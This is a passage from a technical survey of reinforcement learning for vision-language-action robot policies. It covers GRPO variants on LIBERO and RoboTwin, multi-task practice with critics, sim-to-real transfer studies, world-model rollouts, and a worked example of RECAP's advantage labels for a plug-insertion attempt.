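Li and colleagues tested how few demonstrations a policy needs before RL. They used a token-based version of OpenVLA with a sparse reward on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. With one demonstration per task, supervised fine-tuning reached an average success rate of 48.9%, and RL raised it to 96.9%. With 50 demonstrations per task, the same model reached 91.0% before RL and 99.1% after. The gain was largest on the long tasks, where RL raised the success rate of the policy trained on one demonstration per task from 17.3% to 91.7%.

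RL replaced nearly all of the demonstrations, but each run took one or two days on eight GPUs, and every task needed a simulation with an automatic check for success. For a physical task, building that simulation could easily take longer than recording another 49 demonstrations.

Tan and colleagues (2025) report an even larger jump: their method, RIPT-VLA, raised the success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration from 4% to 97%. RIPT-VLA subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +0.86 (1 − 1/7) and each failure −0.29 (0 − 2/7). GRPO would give the same 3:1 ratio, but its division gives more weight to groups in which few or nearly all rollouts succeed.

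Li and colleagues made three changes to GRPO to increase exploration. They discarded groups of attempts that all had the same outcome, raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, and sampled actions at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely actions more common. Each change improved success on LIBERO's long tasks by 10 to 15 points. They also removed the KL penalty, which slightly improved performance and cut training time by about 10%. The benefit of removing the penalty may depend on the simulator's exact success check and may not carry over to a flawed reward model.

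None of these changes helps a policy that never succeeds. On five tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, Li and colleagues started RL from three levels of competence:

| Demonstrations per task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

They conclude that gains are negligible when the initial success rate is below about 5%. This fits the results for picking up two bottles at once, where reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 1.2% to 4.3% when the policy had first been trained on 100 demonstrations, but from 29.7% to 68.3% when it had been trained on 1,000. However, RIPT-VLA's large improvement from 4% suggests that 5% is not a fixed threshold. The number of rollouts the researchers can run and how similar the failures are to successes probably matter too.

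RL also led the policy to a method that was absent from the demonstrations. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot, and in every demonstration it grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After RL, the policy often pushed the can into place instead. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut" and also found it in tasks that involve placing one object beside another. Perhaps some failed grasps in early rollouts nudged the can to the right spot, and training then reinforced the pushing.

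Pushing earns the same reward as carrying because the reward covers only the outcome. Pushing is a sensible shortcut for a closed can on a clear table, but with an open can it might cause a spill that the reward doesn't penalize. Imitation would have preserved the demonstrators' unstated preference for lifting, but the RL reward didn't include that preference.

### Rewarding speed without punishing slow successes

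GRPO as described above gives every success the same reward, however long it took. *Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) addressed this by discounting the reward once for each action chunk the robot used.

Discounting the reward by rollout length creates a problem in groups where every rollout succeeds. If half the rollouts take 20 chunks and half take 40, their rewards with γ = 0.99 are 0.82 and 0.67. Ordinary GRPO gives the fast ones an advantage of +1 and the slow ones −1, so training discourages the slow rollouts even though they succeeded. *Z-1* instead subtracts the lowest reward in the group, which gives the slow rollouts 0 and the fast ones +0.15. On a simulated task of moving an object from a stove to a counter, ordinary GRPO made rollouts much shorter but was slow to improve the success rate, while the *Z-1* method improved both.

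The correction doesn't apply to groups with both successes and failures, where a slow success can still have a negative advantage. If six rollouts succeed after 10 chunks, one succeeds after 40 and one fails, the mean reward is 0.76. The slow success receives 0.67, which is below the mean.

Another technique in *Z-1* is to copy the simulator's state partway through a task. For example, one rollout brings the gripper up to the faucet, and the software copies that exact state for the rest of the group. All the rollouts then begin the difficult part from the same point, so differences in reward reflect how they turned the faucet and not how they approached it. This outperformed ordinary GRPO on the faucet task. A physical robot's state can't be copied this way, although careful resetting can come close on simple tasks.

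Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the complete recipe raised average success from 67.4% to 80.6%. Sink and faucet tasks improved most, from 63.2% to 94.3%, while microwave tasks stayed at 94.8%. The team chose a different combination of techniques for each task and tested each technique individually on one task, so it's unclear how much each technique contributed to the overall gain.

### Which unfamiliar conditions RL helps with

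High success on practised tasks could just mean that the policy has adapted closely to them. Liu and colleagues therefore compared RL with supervised fine-tuning under conditions that differed from training. The simulated robot had to put an object on a plate, and training varied the object, the table and the positions. The supervised policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates efficient paths. More demonstrations did not improve it further. The RL policy started from 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it.

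The tests fell into three groups. Visual tests introduced new tables or overlaid distracting textures on the image. Semantic tests used new objects, containers or wording, or added a second object or container. Execution tests changed the starting positions of the robot or the objects, or moved the object during the rollout. The results table gives the average success rate for each group, with the relative drop from training conditions in brackets.

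| Conditions | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78% | 94% |
| Visual changes | 64% (−18%) | 77% (−18%) |
| Semantic changes | 54% (−31%) | 73% (−22%) |
| Execution changes | 40% (−49%) | 78% (−17%) |

RL helped most with execution. When the object moved during the rollout, the RL policy succeeded 75% of the time and the supervised policy 29%. The supervised policy tended to keep moving towards the old position, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such cases. The RL policy had made many mistakes during practice and had learned to recover from them. Demonstrations by people, especially with corrections, would include more recoveries than a planner's, so a supervised policy trained on them might narrow the gap.

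RL didn't make the policy more robust to visual changes. The RL-trained policy had a higher success rate than the imitating policy in every visual test, but only because it was already better without the changes. Both lost about 18% of their performance. This makes sense if RL mainly helps a policy handle the variation it encounters in training. Both policies had trained on the same 16 tables, and neither had seen the distracting textures.

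In the semantic tests, RL made the robot much better at finishing the task but only somewhat better at grasping the object named in the instruction, so the higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the robot understood the instruction better. With two familiar objects on the table, RL raised the success rate from 61.5% to 75.0%, but the share of rollouts in which the robot grasped the correct object rose only from 79.7% to 82.3%. Most of the gain came after the robot had picked up the correct object. With two unfamiliar objects, correct grasps rose from 65.6% to 75.0% and successes from 29.7% to 57.8%.

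Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for RL when they trained on nine LIBERO tasks and tested on a tenth. The starting policy had already learned from one demonstration of every task, including the tenth. Further supervised training on the nine often reduced success on the tenth to zero. RL improved success on the tenth in all nine comparisons, once from 43.3% to 71.8%. RL can therefore strengthen a weak skill while the policy practises related ones.

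### Practising many tasks at once

Most RL fine-tuning focuses on one task, which seems wasteful for a model that can attempt hundreds. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested whether practising many tasks also improves a policy on tasks it hasn't practised. They started from π0.5 and used MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of simulated homes where the robot must pick up a named object. Their training sets contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. The 16-task set had four objects in four scenes each, and the 144-task set had twelve objects in twelve scenes each. The starting policy succeeded about 30% of the time on every set, so the larger sets were more varied but no easier.

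They compared three ways of learning from the same kind of practice:

- **Filtered supervised fine-tuning** keeps the successful rollouts and trains the policy to imitate them.
- **Best-of-N** leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic on all the rollouts. At each decision the policy proposes 32 chunks, and the robot executes the one with the highest score from the critic.
- **OGPO** (off-policy generative policy optimisation) also trains a critic, then uses it to change the policy. In each recorded situation the policy generates 32 chunks, and a chunk's advantage is its score minus the group's average. A PPO-style update makes the steps that produced the better chunks more likely.

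Like GRPO, OGPO compares members of a group, but it uses the critic to compare possible chunks in a single situation, whereas GRPO compares complete rollouts. OGPO can reuse old rollouts, as other off-policy methods can, but it depends on the critic's accuracy.

All three methods improved the policy on the tasks it practised, but the two with a critic improved it far more. With a single training task, OGPO finished 53 points ahead of filtered fine-tuning, and best-of-N finished 26 points ahead. With several tasks, OGPO led by 43 to 50 points and best-of-N by 15 to 21. One likely reason is that a critic can learn from both successful and failed rollouts, while filtered fine-tuning ignores the failures and imitates every action in the successes, including clumsy ones.

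Practising a single task made the policy worse at picking up objects it hadn't practised with. With enough training tasks, OGPO and best-of-N made it better at this instead. The largest gains over the starting policy were 58 points in new scenes with familiar objects and 39 points with new objects. Filtered fine-tuning generalised much less.

More tasks also meant more practice, because each task came with at least 200 rollouts of its own, but a separate experiment helps to show that variety itself matters. With best-of-N and eight training tasks in both cases, practising with eight objects gave a success rate on new objects 9.4 points higher than practising with one object in eight scenes. Practising in eight scenes gave a success rate 6.6 points higher in new scenes. With OGPO, practising with more objects helped with both new objects and new scenes, whereas even 16 scenes of a single object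 hardly improved the policy's handling of other objects. New objects often need a different grasp, while a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees.

The averages hide some serious losses. On wine bottles, which were not in any training set, OGPO succeeded 12% of the time after practising 144 tasks, well below the starting policy. Best-of-N reached 44%, up from 24% with 64 tasks; the larger set added other bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. An engineer who looked only at the average would choose OGPO and might not notice that the robot had become much worse with wine bottles.

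Best-of-N avoids some of this forgetting because it never changes the policy, but it makes each decision slower. Proposing and scoring 32 chunks took 511 milliseconds, versus 146 for one. Eight chunks took 233 milliseconds and worked nearly as well as 32, so Korniak and colleagues suggest using eight on a real robot. OGPO uses a single chunk after training.

The comparison is imperfect because filtered fine-tuning retrained the entire model, while OGPO retrained only the action expert. In a separate test on 64 tasks, filtered fine-tuning lowered success on new objects by 10.6 points when it retrained the whole model and by 2.2 points when it retrained only the action expert, so some of the forgetting comes from changing more of the model. But filtered fine-tuning of only the action expert barely improved the practised tasks, so this difference can't explain OGPO's lead.

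Training on many tasks together also saved computation. Sixteen separate runs needed 2.9 times as many training updates as one best-of-N run on all 16 tasks for a similar improvement, although the separate specialists were slightly better on average. Reusing a critic was less successful. On new tasks, the policy did better at first with a critic already trained on 64 tasks, but a critic trained from scratch was as good after one round of practice and better after that.

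This much practice would be very difficult outside a simulator. On the largest set, OGPO and best-of-N each used 15 rounds of 20 rollouts for each of 144 tasks, or 43,200 rollouts per run. At one minute per rollout, including resetting the scene, a single physical robot would have to run continuously for 30 days, and someone would have to supply and replace the objects.

The improvement on unpractised tasks also disappeared when the tasks had less in common. Korniak and colleagues repeated the experiment with filtered fine-tuning and best-of-N on up to 64 LIBERO tasks, then tested the policies on 25 others, which often involved different objects, movements and goals. Neither method improved performance on the unpractised tasks. The policy lost little of its original ability with best-of-N, but a substantial part of it with filtered fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' gains on LIBERO came from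 closely related tasks that the policy had already learned from one demonstration each.

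## Transfer trials: from the simulator to the physical robot

The gains in the previous section all came from simulators, and they matter only if the policy also works on a robot. That depends on how differently the simulator and the robot respond to the same action. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* puts the difference in two equations:

next simulated situation = f_sim(x, u, e)

next real situation = f_real(x, u)

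Here x is the current situation, u is the robot's action, and e is the simulator's settings, such as the masses of objects. The sim-to-real gap is the mismatch between the simulated and real results. An engineer can adjust e or write a better f_sim, but can't adjust the real world. A policy that relies on cameras faces a further mismatch, because the same situation looks different in simulated and real images.

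### Where simulators and robots differ

Appearance covers textures, lighting, shadows and the exact position of the camera. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 in a simulator to put objects on a plate, then ran it on a real arm with a similar camera view. The policy often grasped objects near the centre of the image but missed badly near the edges. A small error in the simulated camera's angle or lens could explain this.

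Contact and friction are hard to simulate because they depend on details too small to model. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their simulated objects from simple convex pieces and treated everything as rigid. They acknowledge that this leaves out soft materials, small contacts and variations in friction. For example, a real Ethernet port may have a rough edge that stops the plug but is missing from the simulation.

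Actuators don't carry out commands exactly, and they respond late. Fei and colleagues mention that motors change temperature while the robot runs, a disturbance that simulators usually leave out. The camera adds delay, as does the time the policy takes to compute an action. If a gripper moves at 10 centimetres per second and the loop takes a tenth of a second, the gripper moves a centimetre between the policy's observation and the resulting action. A simulator that pauses while the policy computes doesn't reproduce this error.

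A simulator can report positions and forces exactly, but a real force sensor is noisy and its readings drift. Simulated readings include these errors only if someone programs them in.

Lastly, a simulator contains only the situations that someone thought to include. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a 2025 podcast interview, Tobias Springenberg of Physical Intelligence describes a robot that folded flat sheets of cardboard into chocolate boxes. A new shipment arrived with poor perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot sometimes put two on the table at once. A simulator that supplied one clean sheet at a time would not have produced this problem, even if its physics were accurate.

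### Measuring, varying and copying the real world

System identification means measuring the real robot and choosing the simulator settings e that best reproduce its behaviour. Shi and colleagues recorded one movement of a real arm, replayed the same commands in simulation, and used an optimiser to adjust the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. Afterwards the simulated gripper stayed within about 2 centimetres of the real path. That is a large error for inserting a plug, although a policy that receives new images can correct some of it. They measured the error on the same movement they had used for tuning, so it may be larger on other movements.

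When no simple formula fits the hardware, engineers can learn part of the simulator from data. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich did this for the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trained a neural network on recordings of the real motors to predict the torque each command would produce. They then put the network inside the simulator and trained walking policies there that worked on the real robot.

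Domain randomisation draws a new e for each rollout, or even each image, instead of looking for a single best one. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional solver chose which face to turn. The policy trained entirely in simulation, and an algorithm widened the range of physical and visual conditions as the policy improved. Both projects trained specialised policies from scratch, before VLAs existed.

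A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular real scene. In *VLaRL* (2026), Saito, Kim and colleagues recorded 32 demonstrations per task on a real robot, used software to estimate where the objects were, and rebuilt each scene in a simulator. This gave them roughly matching real and simulated images. But images alone rarely show how much a drawer sticks, so a twin can look right and still simulate the wrong forces. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version, which turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing.

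### Which differences matter most

Most projects combine several of these techniques, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, varied them separately and ran more than 10,000 trials on a physical robot. They trained a version of OpenVLA on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five two-armed tasks, including clicking a bell, stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. The policies had no real demonstrations of these tasks. Averaged over the five tasks, success on the real robot depended on what varied in the demonstrations:

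| What varied in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. A new background only teaches the policy to ignore the background. When the table or camera moves, the same object appears in a different part of the image, so the policy has to learn how image positions relate to movements. Changing the conditions at every simulation step instead of once per rollout also helped, raising success from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for background, but by less than one percentage point for lighting.

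More realistic images helped too, but beyond a medium setting the improvement was marginal. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of physics by giving the simulator extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness. Correct physics gave better results on the real robot, but made less difference than realistic images did. This may not hold for tasks that depend on fine contact. Pushing a connector into a tight port, for example, probably doesn't tolerate the errors in friction that stacking bowls does.

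Jin and colleagues then retrained the model to output actions as tokens, applied the SimpleVLA-RL recipe of Li and colleagues in simulation, and tested the result on the same physical tasks.

| Training | Unfamiliar simulated scenes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Then RL in a fixed simulator | 53.4% | 33.4% |
| Then RL with domain randomisation instead | 70.8% | 42.8% |

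RL in simulation therefore made the policy far better on a real robot that it had never practised on. But success rose even more in simulation, so the gap between simulated and real success grew from 13 percentage points to 28. Either simulation optimisation bias or errors shared by all the simulated scenes would produce this pattern. The gap was largest on the hammer task, with 72% success in simulation and 16% on the robot.

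It's also unclear how much RL adds once the demonstrations are varied enough. Supervised training alone, with all five kinds of variation, reached 37.8%, only 5 points below the best RL policy. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models output actions in different ways and the RL policy started from unvaried demonstrations. An engineer who already has a randomised simulator might still try better demonstrations before RL, since they need much less computation.

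### Adding real demonstrations to simulated practice

A policy that trains only in simulation can become worse at handling real images. Shi and colleagues designed RL-Co to prevent this by also training on real demonstrations throughout. They tested the method with OpenVLA and π0.5 on four single-arm tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing the cube of a named colour, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer.

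RL-Co begins with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. An operator recorded 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task, and software adapted them to new simulated scenes to produce 1,000 more. Training minimises

α × (error on simulated demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (error on real demonstrations).

For π0.5, α ranged from 0.5 to 0.98 depending on the task. The real demonstrations teach the policy what the robot will encounter, and the simulated ones make it competent enough in the simulator for RL to work.

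The policy then practises in simulation with PPO, while training continues to penalise errors on the real demonstrations:

total loss = RL loss + β × (error on real demonstrations).

The extra term has a similar purpose to a KL penalty, although this β is a different quantity from the penalty's strength. The term keeps the policy close to the demonstrators' behaviour on real images, whereas a KL penalty would act only in the simulated situations that the policy practises.

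Success rates on the physical robot were as follows:

| Model and task | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, object in bowl | 6.3% | 23.4% | 57.8% |
| OpenVLA, push cube | 20.0% | 51.7% | 68.3% |
| OpenVLA, open drawer | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLA, close drawer | 10.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| **OpenVLA, average** | **9.1%** | **40.0%** | **64.0%** |
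| π0.5, object in bowl | 71.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| π0.5, push cube | 0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| π0.5, open drawer | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| π0.5, close drawer | 35.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| **π0.5, average** | **26.7%** | **45.9%** | **66.1%** |

RL raised success by 24 percentage points for OpenVLA and 20 for π0.5, compared with supervised training on the same mixture of demonstrations. For π0.5, about two thirds of the gain came from opening the drawer, where success rose from 2 in 20 trials to 13 in 20. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but 20 trials are too few to measure it precisely. Shi and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each combination of model, task and method, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs.

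Shi and colleagues tested whether RL helped only by producing better simulated examples for a policy to imitate. They used ordinary supervised learning to train a policy on an RL policy's successful simulated runs, together with the real demonstrations. This policy reached 20% on the drawer task, compared with 65% for RL-Co, and 75% on the bowl task, compared with 81%. Imitating an RL-trained expert may therefore be enough for an easy task.

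Training needed both real and simulated demonstrations. On the bowl task with π0.5, success fell to 6.3% when neither stage used real demonstrations, and was only 10.9% when the simulator's textures were heavily randomised but no real data was used. Without simulated demonstrations, the policy still almost never succeeded in simulation after three million steps of practice. This agrees with the earlier finding that RL needs a policy that already succeeds occasionally.

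RL-Co also saves human work, especially if several tasks share a simulator. With 20 real demonstrations, it opened the drawer more often than a policy trained on 200 real demonstrations alone. Recording 200 real demonstrations took about two working days, and building the simulator took about one working day for all four tasks. At those rates, RL-Co needs about half a day of human work per task if four tasks share the simulator, and a little over a day if there is only one task. Generating data and running RL for the drawer also took about 11 hours of unattended computing.

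RL-Co helped less with precise work. In an additional test, the robot had to insert a peg 2 centimetres wide into a square hole 2.25 centimetres wide. RL-Co raised success only from 32.5% to 42.5%, even though the gap around the peg was much larger than in most real connectors. Shi and colleagues list other limits: one type of robot, a few tabletop tasks, two test sessions per condition and a simulator that handles only rigid objects. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cables, cloth or cardboard.

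### When simulated scores mislead

Engineers often use simulated scores to choose which version of a policy to try on the robot. Shi and colleagues did so, and on the two tasks they checked, real success generally rose with simulated success during training. But this method can fail badly when the policies have learned from different data, as a trial by Fei and colleagues shows. They tested four versions of π0.5 on a real arm, with 25 attempts each at picking up a carrot, a banana and a pepper. The real demonstrations showed only the carrot.

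| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 16,800 simulated demonstrations | 47.0% | 0 of 75 |
| The same, then RL in simulation | 91.9% | 20 of 75 |
| 50 real demonstrations | 6.9% | 19 of 75 |
| The same, then RL in simulation | 73.5% | 28 of 75 |

The policy trained on simulated demonstrations scored nearly seven times as high in the simulator as the one trained on real demonstrations, but never succeeded on the robot. This simulator is exploitable in the sense used in the theory section, because it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their results on the robot. An engineer who chose by simulated score alone would have picked the second policy, although the fourth did better on the robot.

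Nevertheless, RL in the same simulator raised one policy's success rate from zero to about a quarter. Fei and colleagues suggest that simulated demonstrations are too perfect to prepare a policy for real disturbances, and that learning from reward may transfer better than copying an expert. Practice in recovering from mistakes may also have helped, as it did in the simulated tests by Liu and colleagues. The evidence is weaker for the policy that started from real demonstrations, because its increase from 19 to 28 successes could be chance. Its successes with the carrot, the familiar object, fell from 13 to 11, while its total for the other two objects rose from 6 to 17, so simulated practice may have made its grasp more general but slightly less reliable on the carrot.

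Simulated demonstrations can transfer without RL. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions. After training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 14 of 40 real trials of lifting objects, opening a drawer and putting a strawberry in a bowl. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues varied the camera's position and angle as well as textures, lighting and object placement. The camera variation may be one reason their policy worked where Fei and colleagues' policy failed, given what Jin and colleagues found about cameras, but the models, robots and tasks also differed.

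Saito and colleagues reduced the risk of transfer by leaving the VLA unchanged and training a small policy to correct it. The robot executes

action = VLA's action + 0.1 × correction.

The small correcting policy receives the VLA's proposed action, the robot's position, the force at the robot's wrist and the VLA's internal representation of the scene. The team trained it entirely in simulation. Because simulated and real images produce different internal representations, the team also trained a network, the mapper, to convert simulated representations into ones that resemble the real ones. The policy was trained on these converted representations, so it could use the real ones on the robot without conversion.

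The corrections raised real-world success for both VLAs tested, Flower and GR00T N1.7, on pressing a button, pushing a block, stacking cups and closing a drawer. Each of the eight combinations had 40 trials. With Flower, button pressing rose from 67.5% to 100% and block pushing from 22.5% to 50%. With unfamiliar objects, success rose from 16 to 23 of 40 trials when pushing new shapes and from 22 to 25 of 40 when stacking new cups, though the second difference is well within chance.

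Without the mapper, the corrected policy failed all 40 real trials of block pushing and all 40 of cup stacking. The uncorrected VLA had succeeded 9 times at block pushing. A correction that doesn't transfer can therefore be worse than none, even when it is only allowed to change the action slightly.

Gains in the simulator didn't always match gains on the robot. Even before RL, Flower stacked cups much better on the robot than in the simulator, and the corrections then helped only a little. Saito and colleagues point out that the mapper handles differences in images but not in friction, contact or the flexibility of objects. An engineer would still have to measure these separately or include them in the randomisation.

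### Practising inside a learned world model

The physics of cardboard is hard to write down, but a camera can record how cardboard behaves. A world model learns from such recordings to predict what the cameras will show after a given action, so the policy can practise on predicted video without a hand-built simulator. Karol Hausman, also of Physical Intelligence, says in the Sequoia interview that world models and RL address the same problem of working out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

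Several methods train VLAs on imagined rollouts, including VLA-RFT, WMPO and RISE. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WISE*, examined when such rollouts are worth making and how far to trust them. Their method works as follows:

1. In a real situation, the policy proposes several action chunks.
2. For each chunk, the world model predicts the images from the wrist camera and an outside camera. The policy chooses its next chunk from the predicted images, and the process repeats for a few chunks.
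3. A reward model scores the predicted images for progress and completion, and estimates how confident it is about the progress.
4. Training compares the scores within the group, as GRPO does, and makes the better initial chunks more likely.

The score for a rollout is G − αB + βT, where α and β are weights. G is the total forward progress, with uncertain estimates counting for less; B is the total backward progress; and T is the highest completion score of any predicted image. Only the first chunk becomes a training example, because it is the only one that starts from real images.

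The policy can learn to exploit errors in this process. Suppose eight chunks are equally good and random prediction errors shift their scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores will be about 0.14 too high on average, and training will favour that chunk even though it is no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues run the world model twice on each chunk and average the scores, which would reduce the excess to about 0.10. They also discard a group if the chunks' rankings differ greatly between the two runs.

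Repeating a round can't remove an error that occurs every time. If a world model has learned mostly from successful grasps, it may show the object rising with the gripper even when the fingers have missed it. Both rounds will then show the same false success, and training will reinforce the miss. A reward model with the same blind spot won't catch the mistake.

Errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the one before. If every chunk has a 5% chance of a serious prediction error, a three-chunk rollout has an 86% chance of avoiding such errors, and a twenty-chunk rollout only 36%. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the rollouts short. They also trained a small network to recognise when the robot is interacting with an object, and use the world model only then.

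On three simulated tasks, this selective version raised the policy's success rate from 57.8% to 68.3%. Imagining rollouts throughout the task raised it only to 60.4% and used more than four times as much GPU time. The reward mattered just as much, since training with a score based only on progress or only on completion left success at 57.3%, no higher than before training.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the policies on a physical robot in four tasks, which were moving an object, stacking two cubes, opening something, and opening and closing it. In standard conditions, average success rose from 60.0% to 77.5% for π0 and from 61.3% to 77.5% for π0.5. When the layout, lighting, surrounding objects or instruction changed, it rose from 42.5% to 68.8% for π0 and from 50.0% to 71.3% for π0.5. The gains are substantial, but the tasks overlap because opening is the first half of opening and closing.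 The results also don't show that a world model can replace a simulator for long practice, since every imagined rollout was short and began from a real situation.

### The dispute over simulated and real practice

Vedder argues for RL in conventional simulators by analogy with language models, which also began with imitation and became much more reliable through large amounts of RL in artificial environments. He thinks it is unrealistic for people to correct a robot by hand on every new task. Practice in a simulator doesn't need this supervision, and scenes copied from reality would provide the variety. Companies that sell simulation tools are also optimistic. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) writes for NVIDIA that simulation is moving beyond walking robots to aligning gears and connecting cables.

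Springenberg and Hausman prioritize real-world experience over simulation. Springenberg does so mainly because of the long tail of failures that nobody would think to simulate, such as the stuck cardboard. Hausman also argues that simulating walking mostly requires a good model of the robot's own body, which engineers have to build only once, but simulating manipulation would require them to model every object the robot might touch. He said in 2025 that he had not seen RL in simulation succeed in manipulation as it had in walking.

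The 2026 trials weaken that last point. Jin, Shi, Fei and Saito and their colleagues used different models and robots, and all found that RL in simulation improved average success on real manipulation tasks. The simulated objects were often crude, and Shi and colleagues built theirs in only a day. Vision may also partly explain Hausman's contrast with walking. Many walking policies rely mainly on sensors in the robot's body, and Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, says in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) that adding visual input makes transfer much harder. He also considers walking far from solved.

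But the same trials fall well short of Vedder's prediction that RL will make a robot succeed nearly every time. The best average success rate was 66% with RL-Co and 43% in the study by Jin and colleagues. Most tasks involved a few rigid objects on a table, and the one test of a close fit showed a smaller gain. Researchers also set up each task separately, so nobody has yet tested practice across thousands of scenes copied from reality, as Vedder proposes. His proposal could still work at that scale.

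None of these trials directly tests Springenberg's argument, because none ran long enough for a bad shipment to arrive. The two approaches could be combined, though. Once a real robot has encountered stuck sheets, an engineer can add them to a simulator and let the policy practise separating them thousands of times, provided the simulator can model cardboard well enough. Neither side rules this out. Hausman is willing to use simulated data to make robots good enough to deploy, and Vedder wants simulators that start from real scenes.

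These trials show that simulated practice can help a real robot, but not whether it is a better use of people's time than real practice, because none of them compared the two for the same amount of human work. A direct comparison would give two teams the same starting policy and the same number of working hours. One team would build a simulator and train the policy there, while the other would supervise practice on the robot. Both policies would then be tested on the real robot under the same conditions, including some that neither team had prepared for.

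## Trials on physical robots

A policy that practises on a physical robot avoids the sim-to-real gap, but it gets far fewer attempts, and people have to supervise most of them. To work within these limits, some researchers collect hundreds of attempts and then retrain the entire VLA. Others leave the VLA mostly unchanged and train a small network to improve its actions as the robot practises.

### How RECAP turns attempts into labels

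Amin and colleagues retrain the entire VLA with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). The method had to work with a flow-matching policy, whose action probabilities are hard to calculate, and learn from a mixture of demonstrations, corrections and attempts by older versions of the policy. RECAP trains the policy by imitation on all of this data, good and bad, but gives it an input that marks which actions were good.

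The model first goes through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on the target task. Each round of RECAP then has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The algorithm uses the value function to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and labels the action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold.
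4. The VLA trains to imitate every recorded action, with the label as an extra text input that reads "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

When the robot later does the job, its input always includes "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of action that received that label in training.

The reward is −1 for every time step before the end, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure. Without discounting, the return from any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Fast successes score higher than slow ones, and failures score lowest, so the reward encourages both speed and reliability.

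The value function is a separate, smaller network that takes the camera images and the instruction as input. Returns are scaled to lie between −1 and 0, and the network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins in that range. For a task that lasts at most 200 seconds, evenly spaced bins would each cover about a second. The bins can represent uncertain outcomes, such as when a half-inserted plug usually goes in within a second but sometimes jams. Averaging over the bins, weighted by probability, gives a single value. The network learns from the returns the robot received, a method Amin and colleagues found simple and reliable, although they expect that a critic trained on its own later predictions could do better.

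The threshold determines how selective the labels are. For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts was labeled positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the policy already did reliably but slowly, they used about 10%, so that only unusually good progress counted.

A human operator's actions during an intervention always get a positive label, whatever their estimated advantage. Each round of training uses all the data collected for the task and starts again from the pre-trained model, because continuing from the previous round's policy risked gradual drift. A round takes about 200 hours on an H100 GPU on average.

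### One attempt, second by second

Suppose a robot inserts a plug in six seconds, or 300 steps, with a brief correction by an operator. The algorithm compares the value at each moment with the value 50 steps (one second) later:

advantage = −50 + V(one second later) − V(now).

Since V is minus the predicted number of steps left, the advantage is the number of steps the robot has gained on the prediction. With a threshold of +20, the labels might be as follows:

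| Second | What happens | Predicted steps left | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot carries the plug to the port | 350 → 300 | 0 | Negative |
| 2 | It lines the plug up quickly | 300 → 220 | +30 | Positive |
| 3 | The plug catches on the housing | 220 → 260 | −90 | Negative |
| 4 | The operator slowly backs the plug off | 260 → 230 | −20 | Positive (intervention) |
| 5 | The robot gets the plug into the opening | 230 → 60 | +120 | Positive |
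| 6 | It pushes the plug in fully | 60 → 0 | +10 | Negative |

The advantages add up to +50 because the attempt took 300 steps instead of the predicted 350. The robot's mistake in the third second gets a negative label even though the attempt succeeded, whereas GRPO would have given every action in the attempt the same advantage. The final push also gets a negative label because it was only slightly faster than expected. The operator's slow correction gets a positive label, so the policy will learn to copy it.

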